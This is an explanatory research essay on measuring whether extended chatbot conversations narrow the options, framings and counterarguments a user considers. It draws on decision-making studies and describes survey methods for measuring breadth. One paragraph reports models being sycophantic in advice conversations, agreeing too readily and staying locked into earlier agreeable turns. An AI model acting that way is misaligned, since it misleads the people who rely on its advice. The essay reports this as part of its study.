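# Measuring whether extended AI conversations narrow the options a user seriously considers

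## What it means for a conversation to narrow someone's options

People now talk through personal decisions with AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, often over many messages, and the conversation may change which options they seriously consider. A person can start with six options and end with two. This narrowing is hard to detect because nobody can directly observe what another person is considering. It is also hard to attribute to the conversation, since making any decision involves dropping options.

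A hypothetical but ordinary case shows the difficulty. Ruth, a hospital pharmacist in Leeds, has ten days to answer an offer of a better-paid post at a hospital in Edinburgh. On the first evening she thinks of accepting, declining, asking to start after her son's school year ends, asking to do part of the job from home, or showing the offer to her manager in Leeds and asking for a raise. Then she asks a chatbot, "Should I take this job?" Over the next hour and about forty messages, she discusses salaries, rents and schools with it and ends up with a table of pros and cons. By then she is weighing only whether to accept or decline. She hasn't decided against the later start date or the raise, but neither has come up since the conversation moved to rents.

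Questions like Ruth's are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude, its chatbot, from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they themselves should do, and 26% of that group asked about work and careers. Advice conversations may make up a larger share of ChatGPT's use. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) cites an internal OpenAI document in which life advice accounts for 15% of conversations. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic excluded requests for general information or opinions.

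Both chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore reply to whatever a person types. Researchers also use such models to analyze text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so a computer can calculate how close two texts are in meaning; "ask for a later start" should be closer to "delay the start date" than to "decline". An LLM judge is a language model that labels or scores text in place of a human coder. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used one on about 68,000 public prompts to separate people who wanted the AI to settle a personal question from people who wanted help thinking about it.

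### What counts as an option

Researchers have used the word "option" for very different things. In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) found at least four uses, ranging from any statement that bears on a goal, such as a police officer's guess that a suspect has a gun, to the angle and spin of a basketball throw. They proposed defining options as "representations of candidates for goal-directed action".

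An option is a representation in someone's mind, so a person can have an option that has no chance of success. Kalis and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks of going to see the *Night Watch* tomorrow, unaware that the museum will be closed. Conversely, if the Edinburgh hospital would lend Ruth a flat for her first three months but she never thinks of it, the loan is not one of her options, even though it is possible. An option must also be a candidate, something she might decide on, so daydreaming about a view of the Firth of Forth does not qualify. Ruth can weigh an option implicitly, though, without telling herself that she could decide to move.

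Goals and plans play different roles from options in a decision. A goal is a state that a person intends to bring about. It need not be an action, as when Ruth wants to be less tired by Friday. A plan is a sequence of steps she is somewhat committed to, such as giving notice, finding a tenant and hiring a van. An option carries no commitment. "Move to Edinburgh" can name any of the three, so it can be hard to tell from a transcript which one a person means. When Ruth asks how to let her house, she may still be weighing the offer, or she may have already decided to accept it and be planning the move.

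Options also form a hierarchy from general to specific. In an example from Kalis and colleagues, someone first chooses between camping, a cruise and a rented cottage, then between a cottage in France and one in Germany. For Ruth, "accept" is a general option, and "accept with a later start" and "accept and work partly from home" are specific versions of it. A researcher who counts only general options will find two on the first evening and two at the end, and will report no change. One who counts start dates in April, May and June as three options will overstate the range she is considering. The number of general options can also fall while the number of specific ones rises, because a person who settles the general question often begins to think of specific ways to carry it out. A count is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher chooses one level and uses it at both moments.

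*Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference abstract, separates two ways in which a course of action can fail to become an option. It adds to the definition of an option that people must consider the course of action feasible for themselves. Ruth may fail to imagine working partly from home because she lacks information, or she may imagine it but assume that a new recruit cannot ask for it. Telling her that the arrangement exists would help in the first case but do little in the second. A chatbot's reply could therefore also remove an option that Ruth still remembers, by describing it as unrealistic.

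In *Option generation in decision-making research*, the zoologist Oren Kolodny (2013) cautioned against definitions that refer to what goes on inside the mind, because scientists have no direct access to the minds of animals or humans. He welcomed the concepts, and even proposed a model of the inner representations from which options might arise, but urged scientists to base their questions and definitions on what they can observe. His point is fair, but it doesn't require giving up the definition, because what Ruth lists when asked and what she brings up in the chat are both observable. Both are evidence about her options, though they can mislead, since she may mention something only to be polite or keep an embarrassing alternative to herself.

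### The consideration set, the framing and the counterarguments

A consideration set is the set of options a person is seriously weighing at a given time. The idea comes from research on shopping. In *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990) describe consumers who seriously consider a median of four shampoos out of more than 30, and between two and five cars out of more than 160. They also cite an earlier analysis by Hauser of a model that predicts what people buy. Knowing which brands were in the set accounted for 78% of the uncertainty the model could explain, and measures of preference among those brands accounted for the other 22%. The same pattern seems to hold outside shopping. Morris et al. observe in *Generating options* that only a few of the thousands of things a person could eat on a given evening come to mind. Ruth's consideration set had five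 options on the first evening and has two after the chat.

A framing is a way of stating a problem that fixes which goals, facts and options seem relevant. For example, "Should I take this job?" makes salaries and rents relevant and allows two answers. If Ruth had typed "How can I get more interesting work without uprooting my son?", the Edinburgh offer and the talk with her manager would have been two of several ways to do that. Akerlof, Holden and Li give a reason to expect framings to persist. In their economic model of people with limited capacity to process information, a simple narrative can lock in one interpretation of ambiguous evidence. They apply the model to political persuasion, so extending it to a job offer is an analogy.

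A counterargument is a reason against the option or view that the person currently favours. If Ruth leans towards accepting, one counterargument is that her mother in Leeds will soon need more help. By the end of the chat, Ruth could still be considering both of her remaining options but no longer any reason against the one she prefers. A study that counted only options would miss this change. Breadth therefore covers how many distinct options, framings and counterarguments a person engages with, and how different they are from one another. Narrowing is a fall in one person's breadth between two moments.

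### What the model offers and what the user weighs

To find out whether a conversation narrowed Ruth's options, we need to measure which alternatives she considers. The alternatives listed in a chatbot's replies are the easiest to measure, but they don't show what she considered. Economists already have terms for this difference. *Filtering Down to Size* (Emenuga, 2023) distinguishes the menu of available options, the consideration set a person filters from it, and the choice they make from that set. For example, someone who wants a banana looks only at the front row of the display. An observer can infer from the purchase that the buyer considered the item they bought, but not whether they considered any of the others. Similarly, if Ruth declines the job, her choice alone cannot show whether she considered the later start date and rejected it or never thought of it again.

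In Emenuga's model, the consideration set always lies inside the menu. In a conversation, the user may also consider options that the AI never mentions. Ruth brought five ideas of her own, and she may still be considering any of them even if it appears in none of the replies. A reply may also list eight alternatives and leave her seriously considering only two. Advice can affect people less than their opinion of it suggests. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people liked the AI's advice better than a human adviser's, but neither changed what they did when the choice had real stakes.

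### One person's breadth and diversity across people

A group's choices can become more alike without any individual considering fewer options. Suppose a hundred people with job offers like Ruth's talk to the same chatbot, and each ends up weighing five options, more than before, but all hundred have the same five. This convergence of different people's outputs or choices is called homogenization. Individuals can also narrow while the group remains diverse, as when each person ends with a single option but the options differ widely from person to person. Cheng and colleagues treat homogenization as a harm to society, separate from what happens to the individual user, which could arise if many people defer to the same few systems on similar personal questions. Experiments on AI-assisted writing and idea generation often measure this kind of convergence, and we can learn little from their results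 alone about whether Ruth has fewer options in mind.

### Narrowing and unwarranted narrowing

Every decision ends by dropping options, so a fall in breadth is no sign that something has gone wrong. Image theory, the subject of *Broadening the Definition of Decision Making*, treats the screening of options before choice as a large and neglected part of deciding. Hauser and Wernerfelt go further and show when a small set is the rational one. On their account a consumer should add an option to the set only if

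$$E[\max(u_1,\dots,u_n,u_{n+1})] - E[\max(u_1,\dots,u_n)] > d_{n+1}$$

where each *u* is the uncertain worth of an option, *E* is the average over what might turn out to be the case, and *d* is the cost of thinking about the extra option. The left side is the amount by which the best available choice improves, on average, when the set grows by one.

Suppose the better of "accept" and "decline" is worth 60 to Ruth (all the numbers here are made up). Commuting to Edinburgh each week is certain to be worth 40, so it can never be her best choice and there is no reason to keep it in the set. Working partly from home would be worth 90 if the hospital agreed, which has a 30% chance, and nothing otherwise, for an average of 27. But Ruth can ask before she has to answer, so including it gives her 90 three times in ten and 60 the rest of the time, an average of 69. That gain of 9 is well worth the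 effort of sending an email. An unlikely option can therefore be worth keeping in the set when a safe, mediocre one is not, and a conversation that drops whatever looks unlikely will tend to drop the wrong things. The model was built for brands that people buy repeatedly, however, and few people could put such figures on a move to another city.

A more practical test relies on the person's own judgement. Narrowing is warranted if the person, on seeing the dropped options again, would still accept the reasons for dropping them. If someone reminds Ruth of the weekly commute and she answers that she won't be away from her son four nights a week, she had a good reason to drop it. Losing the later start date was unwarranted if, when reminded of it, she says she had forgotten about it.

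Readers can seldom tell from a transcript alone which of the two has happened. In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) studied 62 people who thought over big life decisions with a software agent. The agent sorted their thoughts into feelings and values, practical constraints, and past experience. Whenever it would have steered a lopsided conversation towards a neglected group, it instead described the pattern and asked the user to explain it. Across 232 such moments, 27.6% of the answers described a deliberate judgement about what mattered most, 13.8% named an emotion or need, and 6.9% amounted to not knowing. In one set of 19 moments that were alike from the agent's side, the explanations fell into eight of the study's nine categories. The agent tracked kinds of thought rather than options, and, as Tarvirdians and colleagues acknowledge, people's accounts of their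 own reasons may be rationalisations. Even so, the study is good evidence against inferring a person's motive from a narrow focus.

### Why a long conversation might differ from a single answer

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If Ruth types "so it's basically yes or no" in her third message, the model still uses those words when it writes its fortieth reply. It repeats her phrasing in fluent paragraphs, which she may mistake for a second opinion. Cheng and colleagues note that the outcome of an older decision aid, such as a coin toss, doesn't depend on what the person hopes for, whereas a chatbot's answer may reinforce a leaning already visible in the question. Repetition could also matter, because *Option Awareness* (2016) argues that people are more likely to consider actions that come to mind easily, and an hour discussing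 rents and salaries keeps accepting and declining in Ruth's mind.

Anthropic has some evidence that earlier turns in a conversation influence later ones. Its researchers had newer models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with the person too readily. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so the earlier turns made it harder for the newer models to change direction. In ordinary use, sycophancy appeared in 18% of the guidance conversations in which people pushed back and in 9% of those in which they did not. This comparison is weaker evidence because people pushed back most often about relationships, a topic with a high rate of sycophancy, which may account for some of the difference.

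Splitting a problem over many turns can also make the model's own answers worse. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models made better medical decisions when the choice was reduced to a single either-or question, but did worse overall when the same choices came one after another in an extended dialogue. This finding is about the models' accuracy, not about whether a patient talking to them would have considered fewer options.

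More turns also give a neglected idea more chances to come up. When the agent in the Delft study by Tarvirdians and colleagues paused to point out a lopsided focus and the conversation continued, users chose to switch to a different kind of consideration 74.4% of the time. The study had no comparison group without the pauses, so some users might have switched anyway. Still, the figure makes it unlikely that length alone narrows options, and the content of the turns probably matters more.

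Ruth could also lose options while talking with another person. Friends deciding where to eat rely on shortcuts too, and *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations* (2026) compiles a codebook of them from real dialogues between people. Anthropic concedes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. Ruth might have dropped the same three ideas while thinking alone. Her original five probably didn't cover all her options either. Gettys and colleagues, cited in *Decision making under uncertain categorization*, found that undergraduates working individually came up with only about half of the useful actions for a realistic problem.

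## How people come up with options on their own

People working alone miss good options as well as bad ones, and they seldom know how many they have missed. To judge how a chatbot affected Ruth's options, we first need to know how well people come up with options without one.

### How much people miss

Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, ran five studies of important, personally relevant decisions. The first study looked at decisions where the full set of promising alternatives is not obvious. People identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they missed were on average as good as the ones they found. Siebert later wrote, in *How to become your own decision architect and make better career decisions*, that people identified only 40% of their alternatives and often missed even the best ones.

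The equal quality of the missed and found alternatives matters more than the low count, because people who missed only poor ones would lose little. Suppose someone thinks of four out of ten possible alternatives and is no more likely to think of a good one than a bad one. The best one will then be among the four only 40% of the time. Equal averages don't prove that people are as likely to miss good alternatives as bad ones, but Siebert's remark about the best ones also suggests this.

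The other four studies tested ways of using people's objectives to help them think of alternatives. An objective is something a person wants the decision to achieve. Ruth's objectives include more interesting work and a settled school year for her son. Using objectives this way increased the number and quality of the alternatives people created. The most effective method, according to Siebert, has three steps. Ruth would first look for alternatives that do very well on one objective, however badly they do on the rest, then for alternatives that do well on two, and finally for ones that serve as many as possible. She would probably not do this unprompted. Keeney (2021) observes that people usually take the first alternative that will solve the problem, and Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found that people leave out nearly half of their relevant objectives.

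Psychologists had found similar gaps three decades earlier. At the University of Oklahoma, Charles Gettys led a series of experiments on act generation, his term for coming up with actions that might solve a problem. *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987) reports some of this work, and *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarises the whole programme for the US Navy office that paid for it. In the main task, students imagined that they represented the student body on the university's parking committee and wrote down every idea they had for easing the shortage of spaces, with no time limit. The researchers merged all the ideas into one branching tree, and other people rated how useful each would be.

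The typical student wrote about 11 ideas, of which two or three were good enough to be serious candidates. The tree held 25 that were at least as good. The highest-rated idea, improving the trolley and bus services, occurred to only 7% of the students. A multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was publicizing heavily at the time, occurred to 63%. This small detail suggests that even an unaided list partly reflects what people have recently heard discussed.

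Gettys defended comparing each student with the group's combined ideas by noting that the best student came fairly close to matching them. The others did not fall short simply because they were lazy. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers paid some students up to a dollar for each action, depending on its quality, and others 50 cents for each action of any kind. Neither group did significantly better than students who were not paid by the idea.

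These figures look worse than the one given earlier, that undergraduates found about half of the useful actions. Part of the difference may come from whether researchers count broad categories or specific actions. In a later experiment on the same parking problem, students reached three or four of six broad categories (over half), such as using existing space better or reducing the number of people who need to park. They produced only seven or eight of the 40 more specific actions within those categories (about a fifth).

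The students also underestimated how much they had missed. When asked how many good solutions they had not thought of, they typically guessed about three, but there were more than 20. Gettys compared this to high blood pressure, which patients can have without noticing. He proposed that people judge how complete a list is by trying to think of more items, so a failure to recall items both leaves them off the list and makes the list seem complete.

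With prompting, the students could still think of many of the options they had missed. When students said they had no more ideas, the researchers gave some of them general strategies, such as finding more parking without building any. These students then produced an average of 3.4 additional specific actions. Others got a concrete example of the same strategy, such as painting the lines closer together, and produced only 1.3, mostly small variations on the example. Time alone did less to broaden the search, as students who returned to the problem after a week mainly elaborated on ideas they already had.

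Talking to other people didn't solve the problem either. In one of the Oklahoma experiments, which asked for explanations rather than actions, four people talking together did about as well as the combined lists of 1.8 people working separately. Ruth might have spent an evening talking with friends instead of a chatbot, but that would have had limits too.

### Why some people think of more options than others

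People differ so much in the number and range of options they come up with that these differences can hide many effects an experimenter might look for. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, gave 141 students six minutes each on three problems: parking in a city centre, raising money for a children's charity and saving energy at home. The least productive students listed two options from a single category, and the most productive listed six or seven times as many, covering nearly every category.

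The researchers wanted to know whether people think of options mostly by remembering them. They tested the students' memory, reasoning, mental control and verbal fluency, and asked what they knew about each problem. They also used a standard test of ideation, the ability to come up with varied ideas, in which people list as many uses as they can for objects such as a brick or a tyre. The measures other than ideation together explained 5% to 16% of the variation in how many options students produced. Adding ideation explained another 14 to 19 percentage points, depending on the problem. This suggests that people construct some options rather than simply recall them.

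Recall matters more in some settings. Kaiser, Simon and colleagues (2013), in *The cognitive and neural basis of option generation and subsequent choice*, used simple real-world scenarios and found signs that people retrieve options from long-term memory. Del Missier and colleagues suggest that the role of recall depends on the kind of problem. Someone deciding where to have lunch on campus can rely on experience, while someone raising funds for a charity for the first time has to invent options. In their study, knowledge and experience helped noticeably only with saving energy at home, the most familiar of the three problems.

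Leder and colleagues (2018), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Option Generation in Everyday Life Decision-Making*, asked 157 people to generate options for several everyday situations. The same abilities supported performance across the situations, so they concluded that option generation can be treated as a general ability. Verbal fluency, working memory, ideation and processing speed each predicted it, whereas the originality of people's ideas was distinct from it. Del Missier and colleagues found a narrower mix of predictors, but ideation played a part in both studies.

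If people had a general ability to come up with options, researchers studying AI conversations could use a short test to measure how many a person tends to produce. Data from Del Missier and colleagues only partly support this idea. Students who listed many options for one problem tended to list many for the others, with an average correlation of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the number of categories their options covered, the average correlation was only 0.19. Someone who thinks of many different kinds of ways to save energy may well consider only a few kinds of options when facing a job offer, so testing Ruth on another problem is a poor substitute for asking her about the job offer.

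### The case for a short search

Research on sport suggests that a short list of options is not necessarily a failure, contrary to what the evidence so far implies. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, studied handball players who had to generate their own options in a realistic game situation under severe time pressure. Strategies that produced fewer options led to better and more consistent decisions, and the options players generated later tended to be worse than the ones that came first. The title refers to the heuristic of choosing one of the first options that come to mind.

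It may seem odd that extra options could do harm, since a person can always ignore them. The harm comes from choosing badly among them. Let $q_k$ be the worth of the *k*th option to come to mind, $p_k$ the chance that the person ends up choosing it after considering all *n*, and *c* the cost of the longer search. The longer search pays only if

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k q_k - c > q_1$$

Suppose a player thinks of a pass worth 8, then a shot worth 6, then a dribble worth 3 (these numbers are made up). If the player weighs all three and picks the best 70% of the time, the next best 20% and the worst 10%, the average is 7.1, before subtracting anything for the delay. Taking the first idea would have given 8. Now suppose Ruth is equally good at choosing, but her ideas come to mind from worst to best, worth 5, 6 and 9. She averages 8 if she considers all three and gets 5 if she takes the first. The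 two cases differ only in whether good options come to mind early.

The two lines of research disagree about how strongly an option's coming to mind indicates its quality. Siebert and Keeney report that the options people overlook are as good as the ones they find, which would make coming to mind weak evidence of quality. It appears to be strong evidence in Johnson and Raab's work on handball. Neither finding refutes the other, because they concern very different decisions, though other researchers have also obtained results that conflict with Johnson and Raab's.

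Del Missier and colleagues tested both ideas on the same students, who picked their favourite option after each problem. Trained raters scored the quality of every option. Students who wrote more options had a better best option for fund-raising and energy saving, but their other options were worse on average for parking and fund-raising. The correlations between the number of options students wrote and the quality of their final choice were −0.01, 0.08 and 0.14 across the three problems, none reliably different from zero. The study therefore gives little support to the assumption that longer lists produce better decisions, although the students didn't have to live with their choices, and the raters rather than the students judged what counted as good.

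Schweizer et al. (2016), in *Cognitive and Affective Aspects of Creative Option Generation in Everyday Life Situations*, found that the more options people generated, the more original their most original option was. A longer search is easier to justify for someone who needs an unusual idea than for someone who needs an adequate one.

An adequate option is often enough. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for searching until an option meets a standard set in advance, and then stopping. This can be rational because thinking takes time. If Ruth needs to eat before an interview, the first decent café will do. Hauser and Wernerfelt's rule for consideration sets extends naturally to options a person hasn't thought of yet. Under this rule, the person keeps looking only while the expected gain outweighs the time and effort of searching.

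To stop at the right time, a person has to guess what an unknown idea might be worth, and this guess is often wrong. The Oklahoma students badly underestimated how many good ideas remained. Suppose Ruth rates the effort of another evening's thought at 3 points and sees a 10% chance of finding an idea 20 points better. The expected gain is 2 points, so she stops. If the true chance is 30%, the expected gain is 6 points and she should have carried on. Her rule was sensible, but her estimate was too low, and she couldn't have known that from her experience that evening.

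Jenny Rudolph's 2003 study of anaesthesiology residents, doctors training in that specialty, gives reason to doubt that keeping every option open is the safe course. Residents who fixated on one option did badly, but those who kept every option open did little better. The residents were diagnosing a patient, so their options were possible explanations rather than actions, and the parallel with a job offer is loose. Still, keeping many possibilities in mind seems unlikely to help a person who never tests any of them.

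Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites Rudolph in recommending that software either let people determine which options are best or help them narrow the options to a manageable set. Miller also describes research by Gary Klein and colleagues on expert decision makers, who use intuition to pick a few likely possibilities and then examine them one at a time. Good decision makers look for evidence against each possibility as well as for it. On this view, considering two options can be better than considering six, provided the person still has serious objections to both in mind.

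### When a short list is enough

Whether Ruth should trust her first ideas depends partly on her experience. A handball player has faced similar situations many times and seen within seconds what worked, so the first options that come to mind are likely to be ones that have worked before. Ruth may have moved to another city for work once, or never, so her first ideas could come to mind because they are common or recently discussed, like the multi-storey car park.

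Expertise doesn't guarantee a full list, however. Del Missier and colleagues note that earlier researchers found gaps even among expert mechanics diagnosing faulty cars and among experienced chess players. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting talented students, a problem the students knew firsthand. The students averaged 26 distinct ideas, while undergraduates in earlier studies averaged 12 on the parking and housing problems. But the graduate students also beat undergraduates on a problem where their training gave them no advantage, and they scored about twice as high on the test of finding uses for objects. Engelmann and Gettys therefore credited general ability and left the effect of expertise unsettled.

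*Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (2016) found that both experience and prompting people with their objectives improved the quality of the alternatives they created. The prompts helped regardless of experience, so experts' first ideas may be good but not the best they could produce.

Time pressure also favours a short search. A handball player who spends three seconds on a fourth option will lose the ball, while Ruth has ten days. But time isn't the whole explanation. Del Missier and colleagues found that the average quality of options fell on longer lists even when students had six minutes per problem, so having time for a longer search doesn't make the later ideas good.

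People don't need to generate options when the full set is obvious, as when a shopper can see all the shampoos on a shelf. Siebert and Keeney limited their finding to decisions where the set is not apparent. But a decision can look as if it has an obvious set when it doesn't. A job offer, for example, seems to have exactly two answers. Keeney warns against defining a decision as whether to do something, because that leaves open what not doing it would involve. If Ruth declines the offer, she could do very different things, such as stay as she is, ask her manager for a raise or look for another post in Leeds.

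Siebert describes how, when his own car broke down, he quickly found dozens of cars for sale and spent a long time comparing them. He later decided that buying one had been a mistake, since his real question was how to get around, and public transport or an e-bike might have served him better. He had plenty of options, but they all came from framing the problem as which car to buy.

### What this means for a measure of breadth

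More options are not automatically better, so a researcher can't treat a rise in the count as a benefit or a fall as harm. Siebert's dozens of cars would have a higher count than a list containing one car, a bus pass and an e-bike, though the short list is much more varied. It also helps to know how good the best option is. If a conversation removes only weak alternatives, the average quality of the remaining options rises, but the best option doesn't change.

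The options a person starts with are a fairer baseline than every possible option. Almost everybody would look narrow compared with the 25 good ideas in the parking tree, even before using a chatbot. Asking people whether they have considered everything won't help much, because the Oklahoma students were confident in lists that had missed most of the good ideas.

Where an option came from may also matter. Kaiser and colleagues found that people's choices and brain activity differ depending on whether they generated the options themselves or someone else supplied them. If a chatbot replaces three of Ruth's own ideas with three of its own, the number of options stays the same, but she may treat the new ones differently.

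Even a careful before-and-after comparison of Ruth's own lists can't show whether the narrowing was justified, and it leaves out every good option that never occurred to her.

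## Asking people what they are considering

Before Ruth opens the chatbot and again after she closes it, a researcher can ask her which options she is weighing. Her answers will depend on how the researcher words and orders the questions. Marketing researchers have asked shoppers such questions for decades but have no standard version. Brown and Wildt (1992), in *Consideration set measurement*, found no commonly accepted definition or measure of a consideration set. More than twenty years later, Carson and Louviere (2014), in *Statistical properties of consideration sets*, still listed several rival methods, such as asking people to name the products they considered, having them tick products on a list, or counting everything they had ever bought in the category.

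### Starting with a blank page

The simplest method is free listing, in which people write down their own answers without seeing a list of options. A researcher could ask Ruth, "What might you still decide to do about the Edinburgh offer? Write down everything you have not ruled out, even if it is unlikely, one idea per line." The phrase "might still decide to do" directs her to list options rather than goals, such as being less tired. The question includes "even if it is unlikely" because people typically don't report alternatives they had little chance of choosing, as Carson and Louviere warn. Without those words, Ruth might write only "accept" and "decline" on the first evening as well, and the researcher would never learn that she later stopped considering the other three options.

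The page should have more lines than anyone will fill. In one study that Carson and Louviere describe, car buyers could name up to six cars, and a limit like that would hide a fall from nine options to six. The page also shouldn't give examples. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked MBA students to list what mattered to them in choosing a business school, and gave some of them four sample answers. Those students missed an average of 10.8 objectives they cared about, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no samples. The samples were all about reputation and teaching quality, and probably kept students thinking about those subjects. If options work the same way, a chatbot that opens with four suggestions could make it harder for Ruth to think of others.

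The researcher should ask the same question each time, on a page separate from the chat. If participants type their lists of options into the conversation, the model may bring up options they would otherwise have stopped considering. Asking during the chat, perhaps after the twentieth message, can show when a participant dropped an option. But it also interrupts the conversation and reminds participants of options they have stopped discussing, so only a small random group should get the question then.

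### The master-list method

A short list is ambiguous. Ruth may write two options because she has rejected the others, because she has forgotten them or because she is tired of writing. Showing her a near-complete list after she has finished her own helps to separate these explanations. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, used such a master list to study objectives, in four steps:

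1. People write down every objective that matters to them in the decision.
2. They read a master list of about 30 possible objectives and tick all those that matter to them.
3. They match each objective they wrote to the ticked item, or items, with the same meaning.
4. They rank or rate the ticked objectives by importance.

Ticked items with a match are ones the person thought of unaided, while the rest are things the person cares about but missed. Because people do the matching themselves, the researcher doesn't have to guess what someone meant by "good location", and a person who writes the same thing three times gets credit for it once.

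In the first of three studies, 62 MBA students looked back on their choice of business school. On average, they had thought of only 6.0 of the 13.6 objectives they ticked. In the second, 70 students on a weekend programme for executives had thought of 6.6 out of 14.3. In the third, 28 students were still choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through, but thought of only 6.8 of the 14.8 they later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had thought of 7.4.

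Ticking boxes is easy, so some people may have ticked extra items to look thorough. To check for this, the researchers added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the importance ratings about five days later. Its average rating was only 2.9, so the students weren't approving everything they saw. A bigger problem is that students matched their own objectives to listed items too generously, which makes their original lists look more complete than they were. One student matched "has a good chance of providing a full-time offer" to an item about whether the field was right for them in the long term. The true share of missed objectives may therefore be higher than half. The task also takes patience, and more than a quarter of the participants in the first two studies didn't complete it properly.

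The same researchers later gave 94 students a master-list exercise about buying a poster, then asked them to explain the gaps in their own lists. Of the 78 usable answers, 49% cited thinking too narrowly, such as fixing on a few aspects of the choice, and 36% cited not giving it enough thought. The question opened with a statement that people are often surprised by how much they miss, which may have encouraged the students to find fault with their lists.

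Bond and colleagues also looked for signs of narrow thinking in their 2008 data. They divided each master list into four categories and ranked each student's categories by how many objectives the student had thought of. In the first study, students averaged 2.60 objectives in their highest-ranked category and 0.58 in their lowest-ranked. If they had thought of the same proportion of their objectives in every category, the averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36.

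The ranking could create such a gap by itself, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that people search some categories and neglect others. If a student ticks 14 objectives, spread almost evenly over four categories, and has thought of six of them at random, the fullest category will contain about 2.5 of the six on average and the emptiest about 0.6. Anyone who sorts Ruth's options into categories should compare the result with a random draw of this kind before calling her thinking narrow.

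### Getting people to add what they missed

The 2010 paper also tested ways of helping people find objectives they had missed. In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship, 6.4 on average, and then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones are just as important.

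| Request | Objectives added, on average | Students who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any under four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

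Most of the improvement came from the warning, and asking for a larger number produced more objectives. The objectives students added after a warning were about as important to them as the ones they had started with. Category names also helped, but not reliably more than the warning alone. In the business-school experiment, students who saw category names from the start wrote longer lists than those who got no help (12.7 objectives versus 9.2), but missed just as many of the objectives on the master list.

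In a study of conversations, the warning that people usually leave things out works best as a second probe, after the plain question. If Ruth writes "ask for a later start" only after reading the warning, she had overlooked the idea but could still recall it. If she recognises it only on the master list, it was harder for her to recall. Both results differ from seeing the idea on the list and rejecting it.

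### Adapting the list to options and framings

An objective either matters to Ruth or it doesn't, so a tick is enough. A tick beside an option could mean that she is considering it, that she considered it last week or merely that it sounds sensible. For each option on the master list, she should therefore choose one of four answers:

- "I am considering this now."
- "I considered this and ruled it out."
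- "I had not thought of this, but I would consider it."
- "I had not thought of this, and I would not consider it."

The list should also include an option that hardly anyone would want, as a check on people who agree to everything.

For framings, the researcher can first ask Ruth to write, in one sentence, the question she is trying to answer. The researcher can then show her a master list of other questions, such as "How can I get more interesting work without uprooting my son?" or "What would have to change for me to be happy staying in Leeds?", and ask her to mark any she has been asking herself. Her own sentence is better evidence than the questions she marks, because almost any reasonable question sounds relevant once she sees it written down.

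Researchers need to ask many people to build the list of options, because no one person knows them all. Keeney interviewed 12 Seagate Software executives for about an hour each on what the company should try to achieve. Together they named 39 specific objectives, and the average executive named 14 of them (36%). The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented the company's aims, although Bond and colleagues don't report whether each executive would have endorsed every item. For the internship study, the researchers built the list partly from what the students had written. They also extended their business-school list from 28 items to 31 after several people in the first study wrote in the same extra objectives.

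Researchers can collect counterarguments in the same way. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a program that introduces missing arguments into debates about AI in healthcare. Its developers compiled their list of arguments from the answers of 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society, and acknowledged that no such list can be complete. For job offers in another city, researchers could ask people such as recruiters and those who accepted similar offers. They could also ask people who turned offers down, because they know what someone can do instead.

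Options depend on a person's circumstances more than objectives do. For example, waiting for the children's school year to end is an option only for people with children. A study that uses one master list should therefore recruit people who face the same kind of decision. The items on the list should also be equally general, with one item for a later start rather than one for each month.

### What AI-drafted lists get wrong

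A language model could draft a master list in seconds. *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (Simon and Siebert, 2025) tested how good such drafts are on six decisions for which experts had published sets of objectives, such as how to evacuate large buildings and which drugs to develop. Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for its own set of objectives for each decision, once with a brief prompt and once with a prompt that explained in detail what makes a good set. They scored all 12 sets from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and at least one author of each original paper reviewed the scores.

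Most of the objectives were reasonable individually. The median score for being understandable was 6.25, and for being measurable it was 5. The sets did much worse, with medians of 2.75 for completeness, 3 for avoiding redundancy and 2 for conciseness. The lists for evacuating buildings left out the risks to responders and the effects on friends and relatives, and those for automated driving left out speed and comfort. Eleven of the 12 lists had exactly 20 items. Many items were only means to other objectives on the same list. An automated car's response time, for example, matters because a fast response makes the car safer. The model largely failed to leave out such means, even when the detailed request included an instruction to do it.

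Both faults would distort a measure of Ruth's breadth. She can't tick an option that isn't on the list, so omissions make her own list look more complete than it is. Duplicates make it look less complete, because she could lose three points for missing one idea.

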